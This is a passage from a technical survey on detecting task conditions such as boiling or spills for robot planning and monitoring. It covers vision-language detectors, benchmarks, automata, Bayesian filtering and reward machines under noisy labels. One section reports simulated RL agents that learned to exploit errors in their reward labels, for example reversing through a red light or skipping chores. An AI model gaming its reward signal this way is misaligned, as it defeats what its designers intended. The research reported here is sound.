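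Let v(t) be the vector of the image at time t and qᵢ the vector of phrase i. Each phrase has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and a sign pᵢ, which is 1 if the phrase describes boiling water and −1 if it describes water that isn't boiling. The score is

a(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ (v(t)·qᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The program rescales the score to run from about 0 to 1,

â(t) = (a(t) − a_min) / (a_max − a_min),

where a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest values of its three-second moving average. It then fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the result:

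f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(t − β))).

A larger α makes the curve steeper, and a larger β moves the rise to a later time. If r is the typical error of the fit (the root mean squared error), the quality of a set of weights is

E = αβ / r.

So the best weights give a score that rises sharply, late and with little noise. For example, an invented curve with α = 0.2, β = 90 seconds and r = 0.1 has E = 180 and reaches 0.8 at 97 seconds. A second invented curve, with α = 0.05, β = 60 seconds and r = 0.15, has E = 20. It rises more gradually but reaches 0.8 sooner, at 88 seconds, when the first curve is still below one half.

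A genetic algorithm searches for the weights with the highest E. It starts with 300 candidate sets of weights, favours the better ones, combines some in pairs, changes others at random, and repeats this for 300 generations. Kawaharazuka and colleagues also tried other search methods and found no significant difference.

The search needs one recording and no frame labels. A person marked the time of boiling only to score the detector afterwards. But the recording has to start with cold water and end soon after the boil, because E rewards late changes, so choosing when to stop the camera is a weak kind of label. If the camera ran for another ten minutes, the search might select phrases that track the falling water level or steam on the lens.

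In use, the robot computes the same weighted score, rescales it with the a_min and a_max of the original recording, and reports boiling when the three-second average first exceeds 0.8. Kawaharazuka and colleagues compared three versions with CLIP:

- With equal weights on all phrases, the score fluctuated without following the state of the water. The curve didn't fit, E was zero and the timing error was large.
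- With only the single best phrase, the score rose gradually, and the detector fired too early.
- With optimised weights, the score jumped almost exactly when the water boiled, and the detector was off by about one second.

ImageBind, a model that can also compare text with sound and depth images, did reasonably well even with equal weights, and the optimised weights made its score steadier. Three of the five phrases weighted most heavily for water contain "not", so negated phrases contributed substantially to the result.

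The method worked for butter melting, at least with ImageBind, and for frying onions, but it was unreliable for a fried egg, because the white turns opaque almost at once and the yolk then changes only slightly. Boiling is an easy case, since the biggest visible change comes at the end. In a final demonstration, the PR2 waited until ImageBind detected boiling, put broccoli in the pot for three minutes, and fried it once ImageBind detected that the butter had melted.

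These experiments used one heat setting. The 2023 test at a second setting is encouraging, but it used a simpler detector whose threshold a person chose by judgment. In both works the recordings of water end with a boil, so they can show how early or late the detector fires, but not how often it would fire for a pot that stays at 85 °C or one that foams when somebody adds salt.

The rescaling could also be wrong in a different kitchen. Suppose a_min was 0.01 and a_max was 0.05 in the original recording, so that 0.8 on the new scale corresponds to a raw score of 0.042. If darker cookware lowers every raw score by 0.01, even vigorously boiling water reaches only 0.04, and the robot waits forever. If a brighter lamp raises every score by 0.01, the detector fires before the water boils. Recording one boil in the new kitchen and running the search again would probably fix either problem. That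 is little work for boiling, but doing the same for spilled(pot) would require spilling water in every customer's kitchen.

### Turning a proposition into a question

A spill has no gradual build-up to fit a curve to, so asking the VLM a question is a more natural way to detect it. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) uses a question template for each predicate. A program inserts the object's name, which turns holding(bowl) into "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and sends the question to the VLM with the current image. The same template works for every object the robot may encounter, and the answer needs no threshold.

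The engineer doesn't have to write the templates. In S3E (Merler et al., 2025), a language model writes the questions, and the system asks about every combination of predicate and objects at every step. The boiling task needs only two questions per image, but the number soon becomes impractical with more objects, because ten objects produce 90 ordered pairs for each two-place predicate.

The question "Is the pot boiling?" doesn't specify what counts as boiling. An engineer who has a written definition should put it in the question: "Do large bubbles break at least half of the visible water surface? Answer yes, no or can't tell." The five-second rule can stay in the program that collects the answers. For spilled(pot), the question could be whether a patch of water at least 2 cm across lies on the hob or worktop. The definition also requires that the water came from the pot, and the model needs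 earlier frames to check that. CLIP is less suited to such definitions because it scores the sentence as a whole and has no separate step for estimating how much of a surface is bubbling.

Letting the model answer "unknown" helps only if the rest of the system keeps that answer distinct from "true" and "false". *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lets the model answer "true", "false" or "unknown", but then treats "unknown" as "false". For spilled(pot), this has the same drawback as the closed-world assumption.

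### Answering questions for a planner

The benchmark by Merler and colleagues shows what happens when a planner relies on such answers. Its 2026 version has 150 tasks, half of them in Blocksworld, where the robot stacks coloured blocks in columns, and half in simulated homes built on iGibson 2.0. The detector works as follows:

1. The VLM answers a question about every proposition in the initial state, and a classical planner uses the answers to find a plan.
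2. Before each action, the VLM answers questions about the preconditions.
3. After the action, it answers questions about the effects.
4. If an answer differs from what the action's definition predicts, the VLM answers all the questions again and the planner makes a new plan.

For comparison, the same VLMs also chose actions directly, given the image, the goal and a list of possible actions. Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the full test on the best five. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over these five models and four variants of each method.

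| Tasks | VLM as detector, with a planner | VLM choosing actions directly |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, simple | 67 | 22 |
| Blocksworld, medium | 47 | 6 |
| Blocksworld, hard | 24 | 1 |
| All Blocksworld tasks | 46 | 9 |
| Household, simple | 11 | 58 |
| Household, medium | 1 | 27 |
| Household, hard | 3 | 18 |
| All household tasks | 5 | 34 |

In Blocksworld, the camera shows the whole scene, and the stronger models almost never misjudge which block is on or to the left of another. Planning is the hard part there, and a classical planner does it much better than a VLM. In the household tasks, a model can often guess the plan from the text. When Merler and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, one model that chose actions directly still solved 24 per cent of the household tasks, the same as with real images. In Blocksworld, its success fell from 16 to 4 per cent. The direct method's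 lead in the household tasks is therefore weak evidence that it perceives the scene better.

The detector had considerable help. When an action might have changed a predicate about an object outside the camera's view, the simulator supplied the truth value; otherwise, the program kept the old one. The direct method received equivalent information as text. Labelled boxes distinguished objects that looked identical. The simulator also blocked any action whose preconditions were actually false, so the robot learned of the mistake without consequences, whereas in a real kitchen it could light the burner under an empty pot without any such warning.

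Even with this help, a household run can need up to 120 judgments, and a single error can ruin it. At 99 per cent accuracy, with independent errors, 120 judgments would all be right only 30 per cent of the time. The actual accuracies were lower. Three of the tested models, all from 2025, reached these percentages on the household questions, with each range covering the three levels of difficulty:

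| Predicate | GPT-5.2 | Gemma-3 27B | Mistral-Small-3.1 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding | 86–98 | 80–87 | 98–100 |
| ontop | 84–94 | 92–94 | 87–94 |
| inside | 67–94 | 80–95 | 84–100 |
| nextto | 52–73 | 52–63 | 72–79 |
| open | 53–59 | 38–54 | 67–73 |
| reachable | 42–63 | 50–55 | 28–40 |

Even the strongest models score below 90 per cent on the predicates nextto, open and reachable. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, did barely better than that at recognising whether something was open. Newer models may well do better.

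Some of these errors may not be failures of vision. The simulator has an exact rule for when two objects are next to each other, and the short question doesn't include it. Whether the robot can reach a cupboard depends on the length of its arm, which a first-person image may not show at all. Mistral-Small's score for reachable is well below chance, which suggests that the model and the simulator use different definitions of the word. The figures may also exaggerate the problem, because a stuck robot can repeat the same question and get the same wrong answer each time.

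Merler and colleagues found that false alarms and misses stop a run in different ways. In one Blocksworld run, the VLM wrongly answered that an orange block wasn't at the top of its column, so the precondition stayed false in the planner's records and no valid plan remained. In one of the homes, the VLM answered that an open window was closed, so the planner kept trying to open it. Adding the failed action and the earlier answers to the next prompt made almost no difference.

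Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering, gave no consistent gain either. The detector's success went from 47 to 44 per cent in Blocksworld and from 4 to 6 per cent in the homes. For models that wrote out whole plans in the homes, success fell from 39 to 23 per cent. One of these models, Qwen3-VL 32B, exceeded its text limit, but quadrupling that limit raised the average across the five models only to 26 per cent. Reasoning about a visual question can also be fluent but wrong. For the open window, the model inferred from the position of the frame that there was no visible gap.

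In an earlier comparison, a system called DKPROMPT, which combines detectors with a planner, did much better than the direct method, even in simulated homes. Merler and colleagues point out that the comparison had only five tasks, and that DKPROMPT could replan while the direct method had to follow its first plan to the end. When both methods were allowed to replan, the advantage of using detectors with a planner disappeared in the simulated homes.

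The benchmark also assumes that the robot's controller knows when an action has finished. This is reasonable for closing a drawer, but heating a pot finishes when the water boils, which is what the detector has to determine. Merler and colleagues cite *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) for the idea that a VLM could also judge when an action has finished. The robot would then have to query the VLM about boiling(pot) throughout the heating, and a single "yes" before the water boils would stop the heating too early.

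### Listing everything that is true

Answers to separate questions can contradict each other, for example by placing the same cup on the table and in the sink. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) instead has the VLM describe the whole scene in two steps. The VLM first lists the objects and their types, then lists the propositions it judges true. A program restricts the second list to known predicates and to objects of the right type from the first list, so the model can't refer to an unlisted object or call the same pot by two names. The resulting statements are always well formed, but they can still be false or contradict each other.

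In the tests, each prompt contained three worked examples, and the same general instructions served for every kind of scene. Azirar and colleagues published these F1 scores for the lists of propositions in April 2026:

| Scenes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, real photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Cooking, real photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
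| Tower of Hanoi, 3D simulation | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Kitchen-Worlds, simulated kitchens | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The cooking photographs show a few large items, such as a cucumber, a tomato and a bowl. Kitchen-Worlds has smaller objects that are harder to tell apart, and some of its predicates never change, which makes them hard to learn from three examples. In a scene with 20 true propositions, an F1 of 0.85 could mean that the model lists 17 of them and adds three false ones.

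Azirar and colleagues conclude that modern VLMs "already excel at grounding" and that the main bottleneck is the lack of systematic search. This fits the results for blocks better than those for kitchens. Their system also solved 92, 88 and 40 per cent of the simple, medium and hard household tasks in ViPlan, where the best earlier results were 92, 52 and 36 per cent. But the system received the household states as text, so these figures don't measure how well a VLM recognises states in images. Its planner also tries out actions in a simulator instead of checking each one in a new image, so the VLM has fewer judgments to get wrong.

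When the model lists only the true propositions, any proposition missing from the list is taken to be false (the closed-world assumption), so a puddle that the model overlooks counts as no spill. A direct question about the hob at least makes the model give an answer. An engineer could use the list for the general scene and ask separately about safety conditions such as spilled(pot).

### When to train a detector instead

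The scores for prompted models aren't directly comparable with those for Migimatsu and Bohg's trained network, because the predicates and images differ, so we can't use them to choose between the two approaches. But the approaches differ predictably in the resources they require.

A prompted model is the better choice when the predicate vocabulary is large or keeps changing. Adding "the lid is on" takes one new sentence, while a trained detector needs new labels and another round of training. A prompted model also makes sense when positive examples are scarce, as they are for spills, because the engineer can ask about a puddle without having recorded one. Testing still requires examples, so someone has to pour clear water on a dark hob to find out whether the model detects it.

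A trained detector is the better choice when there are only a few predicates, the camera and kitchen stay the same, and the predicates require finer distinctions than everyday language makes. Labels for boiling(pot) are easy to collect, and training on them can match the detector's boundary to the written definition. A VLM learned "boiling" from captions, where the word is probably used for many pots that are only simmering.

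A robot can compare an image with 40 stored phrase vectors ten times a second, but answering questions with a model of 30 or 70 billion parameters takes much more computation. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may also replace it, which changes the robot's error rates. An engineer who has measured those rates should therefore use a fixed version of the model.

Of the two sentence-based methods, scoring suits a gradual change that the engineer can record once from start to finish. Questions suit relations, such as whether the pot is on the burner, and conditions that need a longer definition. In the boiling task, scored phrases or a small trained network would therefore suit boiling(pot), and a question would suit spilled(pot).

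### Predicates that nobody named

In the methods described so far, an engineer chooses the predicates. A VLM can also propose them, which helps when a plan depends on a condition the engineer forgot. Athalye and colleagues built a system called pix2pred that does this from a few demonstrations, the names of the robot's actions, and the predicates in the goal. For each demonstration, the VLM receives the images from before and after every action and suggests propositions that might matter. A program discards those that mention unknown objects and replaces the remaining object names with variables, so that OnTop(apple, table) becomes OnTop(x, y).

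This usually produces more than 100 predicates, many of them redundant or hard to see. The VLM labels all of them in every image, and a search then picks a small set. Let Ψ be the set chosen so far, and let J(Ψ) estimate how hard planning would be with the action definitions that the program can learn from Ψ. At each step the search adds the predicate

ψ* = argmin J(Ψ ∪ {ψ}),

which is the candidate ψ that lowers J the most. It stops when the improvement becomes too small. If the pool contains both NextTo and Touching, the search tends to keep the one that the VLM labels more consistently, because erratic labels make the effects of actions look random.

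The system failed completely when it used the whole pool of predicates instead of a selected subset. When the VLM made the selection, it chose useful predicates such as Cooked but also inconsistent extra ones such as Raw, and the system solved fewer tasks than with the full method.

Athalye and colleagues also tested pix2pred on a real four-legged robot, using six demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table and ten of running a juicer. The robot's plan was correct in all 15 table trials and 10 of 15 juicer trials. A VLM that saw the same demonstrations and planned directly was correct in 11 table trials and 5 juicer trials. All of pix2pred's real-world failures came from the VLM misjudging a predicate at test time, not from a bad choice of predicates. These trials used Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a newer VLM might make fewer of these errors.

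*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts without any predicates and lets the robot experiment. The system adds a predicate only when its current model doesn't account for an outcome. Suppose heat(pot) works in one run and fails in another because the burner didn't light. If the model predicted success both times, some relevant condition must be missing. The system shows GPT-5 both runs and prompts it for a predicate that distinguishes them, such as lit(burner). A similar rule applies when a success and a failure produce the same changes in the known predicates. GPT-5 then evaluates the new predicate in all the recorded images, and the system keeps the predicate only if it helps explain the outcomes across all the runs.

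In a simulated kitchen, Yang and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of getting predicates. The figures are percentages of problems solved, or, in the last column, of impossible problems that the system recognised as impossible:

| Source of the predicates | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human expert, who also defined the actions | 81 | 58 | 100 |
| The simulator's own predicates, with true values | 79 | 22 | 42 |
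| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| GPT-5, asked for predicates in batches | 23 | 2 | 63 |

On the hard problems, invented predicates labeled by GPT-5 did better than the simulator's predicates with perfect labels. A set of predicates can describe every state and still be awkward for planning. Asking GPT-5 for predicates worked badly without a specific pair of runs to explain, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask.

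Yang and colleagues also prove that the learned model's average error tends to zero as it gains experience. The proof assumes that GPT-5 labels every predicate correctly, just as a proof about an LTL formula assumes a correct labelling function, and in both cases the assumption might be false.

Neither system is likely to discover spilled(pot) by itself. pix2pred learns only from successful demonstrations, and if none of them contains a spill, the predicate is false in every image and can't lower J. SkillWrapper does learn from failures, but a robot can spill some of the water and still heat the pot successfully, which leaves no failure to explain. Both systems also discard rare patterns of change as noise, which protects them from the VLM's occasional errors. A spill that happens once in a hundred runs looks much the same as such an error, so the engineer has to add the predicate to the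 vocabulary by hand.

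## From frame-by-frame detections to a verdict on the task

A detector determines whether a predicate holds in one frame, but the formula describes a whole run. An automaton connects the two by reading the detector outputs in frame order. For the boiling formula, this can be the same automaton as in DeepDFA, with the states "waiting", "done" and "failed".

A single wrong reading can have a permanent effect because the automaton can never leave "failed" or return to "waiting". The table shows the automaton in five runs, with a reading every two minutes. The robot switches the burner off as soon as the automaton reaches "done", so in the second run the water never boils.

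| Run | 0 min | 2 min | 4 min | 6 min | 8 min | Automaton's verdict | True verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | waiting | waiting | waiting | done | done | success | success |
| False "boiling" at 4 min | waiting | waiting | done | done | done | success | failure |
| False "spilled" at 2 min | waiting | failed | failed | failed | failed | failure | success |
| Boiling missed at 6 min | waiting | waiting | waiting | waiting | done | success | success |
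| Spill at 8 min missed | waiting | waiting | waiting | done | done | success | failure |

A single false alarm from either detector makes the verdict wrong. Missing the boil wastes only two minutes of gas, because the pot keeps boiling and the detector catches it at the next reading. Missing a spill turns a failure into a success only if the detector misses the puddle in every reading, but here there was only one reading in which it could be seen.

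### How small errors add up

A camera that takes ten frames a second records 4,800 frames in eight minutes. Suppose the spill detector raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of dry frames, and that each error is independent of the others. The probability of getting through a clean run without a false alarm is

0.999⁴⁸⁰⁰ = 0.008.

The automaton would reject more than 99 per cent of perfect runs. If the boiling detector has the same false-alarm rate, its first false "boiling" comes after 1,000 frames on average, or 100 seconds, when the water is still lukewarm. For 99 per cent of perfect runs to pass, the spill detector could make only one false alarm in about 478,000 frames, or 13 hours of video.

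The number of readings matters as much as their accuracy, as it did for the 120 judgments in a ViPlan household run. If the robot checked one frame a second instead of ten, 62 per cent of clean boiling runs would pass. If it checked one every two minutes, 99.5 per cent would pass, but it would miss most short spills.

Independent misses, by contrast, would hardly matter. A puddle that lasts 30 seconds appears in 300 frames. Even if the detector had a 50% chance of missing it in each frame, the chance of missing it in all 300 would be about 10⁻⁹⁰.

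### Why real errors come in runs

Detection errors in real video are not independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A detector that mistakes a lamp's reflection for a puddle will almost certainly do so again a tenth of a second later.

In the next table, the average false-alarm rate stays at 0.1 per cent and only the length of each false alarm varies. False alarms are assumed to start independently of one another.

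| Length of each false alarm | Average number per run | Clean runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| One second | 0.48 | 62% |
| Five seconds | 0.096 | 91% |
| The whole run | 0.001 | 99.9% |

All four detectors have the same accuracy per frame, so an engineer can't use that figure to predict how many runs will pass. They have to run the detector on complete recordings and count the separate false alarms.

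Missed spills are much more likely when the detector's errors are correlated across frames. If it can't detect clear water on a dark hob, it misses the puddle in all 300 frames, and taking more frames doesn't help. If one spill in five is like this, the automaton passes a fifth of the runs with spills.

### Thresholds and runs of frames

The easiest remedy is to adjust, separately for each proposition, the probability at which a detector's output counts as "true". A high threshold suits boiling(pot), because it prevents the robot from stopping early and delays it only slightly. The choice is harder for spilled(pot), because a false alarm would mark a good run as a failure, while a missed spill would let a bad run pass.

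In an invented example, raising the spill threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts false alarms from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent of dry frames but raises misses from 5 to 40 per cent of wet frames. If errors are independent between frames, 95 per cent of clean runs now pass, and the alarm comes less than a tenth of a second later on average. But the detector never reports a faint puddle whose probability stays below 0.9. Choosing such a threshold also takes a lot of video, because the detector now averages only one false alarm in nearly three hours of footage of a dry hob.

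Another simple remedy is to raise the alarm only after several consecutive "true" readings. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per frame and independent errors, requiring two readings lets 99.5 per cent of clean runs pass and delays a spill alarm by 0.1 seconds. Requiring three delays it by 0.2 seconds and leaves about one false alarm in 200,000 runs.

These figures no longer hold if false alarms persist across frames. To ignore a reflection that lasts five seconds, the rule has to require detections in 51 consecutive frames, which delays the alarm by at least five seconds. Each miss restarts the count, which can delay the alarm much longer. If the detector recognises the puddle in 90 per cent of frames, with independent misses, getting 51 in a row takes more than three and a half minutes on average. Requiring detections in 51 of the last 60 frames cuts the average to about six seconds.

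A five-second rule costs nothing extra for boiling(pot), whose written definition already requires it, but for spilled(pot) it would miss short splashes.

### Filtering over time

A fixed rule about frames ignores how likely the event was in the first place. When an event is rare, even a good detector's "true" is often wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through an example with a simulated robot in an office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The robot's coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a machine. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is correct is

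(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65.

More than a third of the detections are false, because the robot has far more chances to mistake an empty square for a coffee machine than to detect a real one.

A hidden Markov filter repeats this calculation at every frame and carries the result forward. It assumes that the true condition seldom changes between frames and that each reading depends only on the condition at that moment. Let b be the current probability that there is a puddle, a the chance that one appears before the next frame, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. Ignoring the small chance that a puddle disappears between frames, the probability just before the next reading is

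b⁻ = b + (1 − b)a.

If the reading is "true", the filter updates this to

b⁻(1 − m) / [b⁻(1 − m) + (1 − b⁻)f].

If it is "false", the new probability is

b⁻m / [b⁻m + (1 − b⁻)(1 − f)].

Suppose one run in a hundred has a spill, so a is 1/480,000. Let f be 0.1 per cent and m be 10 per cent. After a long series of "false" readings, one "true" raises the probability of a puddle to only 0.2 per cent. A second raises it to 65 per cent and a third to 99.9 per cent. If the robot raises the alarm at 95 per cent, it does so on the third "true", a delay of two frames, or 0.2 seconds.

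That is no faster than requiring three frames in a row, but the filter handles missed detections better. If the third reading is "false", the probability drops from 65 to 16 per cent instead of resetting, and another "true" takes it to 99 per cent.

The engineer has to estimate the rates, and the filter still treats errors as independent given the true condition. A reflection that lasts five seconds produces 50 "true" readings, and the filter is almost certain of a spill after three. A crude correction is to take the 50th root of the factor by which each reading multiplies the odds, so that 50 frames count as much as one. With the same rates, the alarm then takes about nine seconds. The engineer could instead add "reflection" to the filter as a separate condition, but this works only if the readings differ in some way between a reflection and a puddle.

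### Tracking a belief over the automaton's states

The filter estimates whether there is a puddle now, but the formula also depends on whether there ever was one. The robot therefore also needs to track how likely it is that there was a puddle earlier. It can do this by keeping a probability distribution over the automaton's states and updating it with the detector's probabilities, as DeepDFA does.

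Using probabilities instead of true-or-false readings doesn't stop errors from adding up. If the detector gives every dry frame a 0.001 probability of a spill, the belief in "failed" after eight minutes is 1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰⁰, or 99.2 per cent, the same as for the automaton that reads only true or false.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, call this method independent belief updating and explain what is wrong with it. Their main example is a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. Suppose it digs at a square that it considers 30 per cent likely to contain gold. After k digs at the same square, the update gives

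1 − 0.7ᵏ

as the probability that it has found gold, which is 51 per cent after two digs and 97 per cent after ten. The correct answer stays at 30 per cent, because either every dig at that square yields gold or none does. The update treats each look at the same fact as new evidence.

The same effect would occur in the kitchen if the robot kept its camera on a doubtful patch on the hob. If the detector gives the patch a 30 per cent chance of being water in each frame, the robot's estimated probability of a spill reaches 97 per cent after one second. The verdicts in DeepDFA depend on the same assumption, though training can partly compensate by pushing the probabilities on dry frames very close to zero.

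Independent updating also can't correct an earlier belief that the task failed. Suppose steam hides the hob, and the robot estimates a 50 per cent chance that there is a puddle on it. The steam then clears and the hob is dry. A puddle would still be there, so there never was one, and the probability of "failed" should drop to zero. But there is no transition out of "failed", so its probability stays at 50 per cent or more whatever the later readings are.

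Li and colleagues use an example of this kind in a proof. They call a method consistent if some detector would let it produce the correct belief for every possible history. Independent updating and simple thresholding are both consistent when the robot can observe the complete state of the world, but neither is consistent in general when part of the state is hidden. Thresholding fails because it always assigns full certainty to one automaton state, even if the correct belief is 50–50.

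### Predicting the automaton's state from the history

The alternative is to predict the automaton's state directly. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) train a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, on complete histories of observations and actions. At each step, the network outputs a probability for every state of the automaton, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. They call this reward machine state modelling because their automaton is a reward machine. The 2024 work calls the general approach temporal dependency modelling and allows any model that maps a history to probabilities over the automaton's states.

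The loss is lowest when the network outputs the correct probability of each state given the history. To minimize it, the network has to learn that a second look at the same patch adds little information, and that a dry hob after the steam clears rules out an earlier puddle. It can learn how the errors are correlated without anyone specifying this by hand, as long as the training data contain those correlations.

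For the boiling task, an annotator could provide the training labels by noting when the pot first boils and when water first spills in each recording. These two times determine the automaton's state at every frame.

In a small task, a filter can do the same job without a new network. Li and colleagues prove that acting under a noisy labelling function is equivalent to a decision problem whose hidden state combines the state of the world with the state of the automaton. If the world is reduced to whether the pot is boiling and whether there is a puddle, the boiling task has at most 12 such combinations. The engineer supplies the probability that a puddle disappears, and the filter keeps a probability for each combination. If the detector falsely reports a puddle once and then reports a dry hob, the probability of "failed" returns almost to zero, because real puddles hardly ever vanish within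 a tenth of a second.

With the rates used earlier, this filter still raises the alarm after about 0.2 seconds. The delay of a trained network has no such formula, so the engineer has to measure it on recordings of spills.

### What the agents did

Li and colleagues tested these methods with simulated agents that learned by trial and error. During training the agents received the true rewards, but they never saw the true labels. The 2024 experiments used four tasks:

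- In Gold Mining, the agent digs for gold and takes it to the depot.
- In Traffic Light, it drives through a junction to fetch a package and drives home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light while reversing. The penalty for running a red light comes only when it gets home.
- In Kitchen, it has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each is already done with probability 1/3, but the agent can't see which until it enters the kitchen.
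- In Colour Matching, a robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour an instruction names, and then enter a portal.

In Gold Mining the probabilities were set by hand. For each of the other tasks, Li and colleagues trained the detectors and the state predictor on the same 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, with the correct labels. The agents then behaved as follows:

| Task | Thresholding | Independent updating | Predicting the state |
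|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs at a nearby square of pyrite, then goes to the depot | Digs at the same squares again and again | Digs at several different squares |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Stays outside | Enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task |

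The agents that failed had learned to exploit errors in their labels. In Gold Mining, the pyrite square had a 60 per cent probability of being gold, so thresholding labelled it as gold with certainty. In Traffic Light, the light is red less than half the time, so thresholding always labelled a reversing agent as not having run a red light.

In Kitchen, independent updating gave each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ of having been done at some point in t steps. After ten steps outside the door, that probability was 98 per cent, so the agent had no reason to go in. Thresholding treated every chore as not done, because the probability of 1/3 at each step is less than one half. This belief was inaccurate, but it led the agent to go into the kitchen and look, so thresholding succeeded in this task.

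In all four tasks, agents that predicted the state learned about as fast as agents with the true labels and ended up with about the same reward. Agents with a general memory but no automaton made little progress in any task, so the structure of the formula helped even with noisy readings.

Colour Matching shows that a good outcome doesn't prove the belief is accurate. When Li and colleagues scored the beliefs on random behaviour, only the state predictor did well. The readings were most uncertain when the car was on the verge of touching a pillar, and an agent that chose its own movements could drive closer.

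Earlier experiments by Li and colleagues used a mining task and gradually moved the probabilities of gold from their true values towards wrong ones. Thresholding tolerated small errors everywhere, but failed once the error at any square was large enough to cross the threshold. Independent updating did poorly overall. A version that counted only the first dig at each square was much more robust, which is strong evidence that repeated counting caused the failures. This fix is hard to apply to a camera, because no two frames are exactly alike, which makes repeated observations harder to identify.

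Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a vision–language model from 2024, as the detector in Traffic Light, without training it for the task. Thresholding and independent updating computed beliefs from its answers that were nearly as accurate as those from a specially trained detector. But the images were clean drawings of a grid, GPT-4o had to identify the colour of one cell, and no agent learned to act on its answers.

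A serious drawback of the state predictor is that it works for only one automaton, so a new formula needs new training, whereas a detector for spilled(pot) can be reused in any formula that contains that predicate. Li and colleagues also warn that a state predictor may do badly when some transitions are too rare to learn from. In the boiling task, the transition to "failed" is that rare, since careful cooks seldom spill. The small filter over pairs is therefore probably the better choice for this task, with a trained predictor as an option once there are plenty of recorded spills.

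### Learning the automaton from noisy readings

So far the automaton has come from a known formula. If nobody has written a formula, a program can try to learn the automaton from the agent's experience, but noisy readings then affect the automaton itself as well as the agent's place in it. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called Prob-IRM, which the 2026 work extends.

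The method assumes that the outcome of each run is known for certain: the agent reached the goal, hit a dead end or had not finished. A person could supply this, as with verdicts on whole recordings. The learning then works in four steps:

1. Bayes' rule turns each sensor reading into a probability, as in the coffee example.
2. The program makes several true-or-false copies of each run by drawing every proposition at random with its probability. The 2026 version makes ten. A doubtful event appears in some copies and not in others.
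3. A logic-learning program called ILASP searches for an automaton that explains the copies. It minimises the length of the automaton's rules plus a penalty for every copy that they don't explain. Copies that come up often carry a larger penalty, so ILASP can ignore a rare one that is probably noise.
4. The agent learns to act with this automaton, using independent belief updating. If its final beliefs disagree too much with the known outcomes, ILASP learns a new automaton, and the agent starts learning again.

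Parać and colleagues tested the learned automata in the simulated office, where the agent had to fetch coffee, fetch coffee and mail, or visit four places in order. Agents using the learned automata usually did about as well as those using hand-written ones, except in the noisiest versions of the harder tasks. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the method was reliable as long as the probability of a correct detection was at least about 0.75. At 0.5, it had not finished after 24 hours.

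They also compared belief updating with thresholding. When detections were 80 per cent likely to be correct, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 made learning impossible because no detection reached it. They say the lower threshold worked because it identified every proposition correctly. This can't be quite right, since one detection in five should have been false. The second result shows the risk of picking a threshold without knowing what probabilities the detector produces.

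In the 2026 version, a neural network chooses the actions, so the method also works in continuous spaces. Parac and colleagues added a simulation in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. When the sensor for the first event was noisy, Prob-IRM solved the tasks in both simulations, except on one difficult set of maps for the four-place task at the highest noise level. An older method that learns automata without allowing for noise did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

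When detections were 80 per cent likely to be correct, agents learned to visit three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. The chance of recording a successful run without a sensor error falls exponentially with the number of steps, so ILASP has fewer clean examples to learn from when tasks are longer.

When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, agents with the learned automaton did better than agents with the correct, hand-written one. At every step there was a small chance of a false reading that took the correct automaton straight to its goal, so the belief that the task was finished grew over time. The program ended an episode once the belief in a final state reached one half, and this belief happened to grow more slowly with the learned automaton. An engineer can get the same benefit deliberately by filtering the readings before they reach the automaton,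 which leaves the meaning of the formula unchanged.

Most of these experiments used sensors with fixed error rates, which are easy to handle with updates that treat each reading as independent. In one test, Parac and colleagues replaced these sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers are closer to a camera detector because, once trained, they repeat a mistake whenever the agent returns to the same square. Agents fell short of the best possible performance whether they used the learned automaton or the correct one.

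## Planning and training with detectors that make mistakes

A detector's errors can cause a robot that plans from its outputs to choose the wrong actions. If an engineer also uses those outputs as rewards in training, the errors can shape what the robot learns to do, which is harder to notice and undo.

### Planning from a single reading

The simplest approach, used in ViPlan's household tasks, is for the planner to treat every detector output as fact and replan after a contradiction. This is enough when the robot discovers its mistakes early and with little loss.

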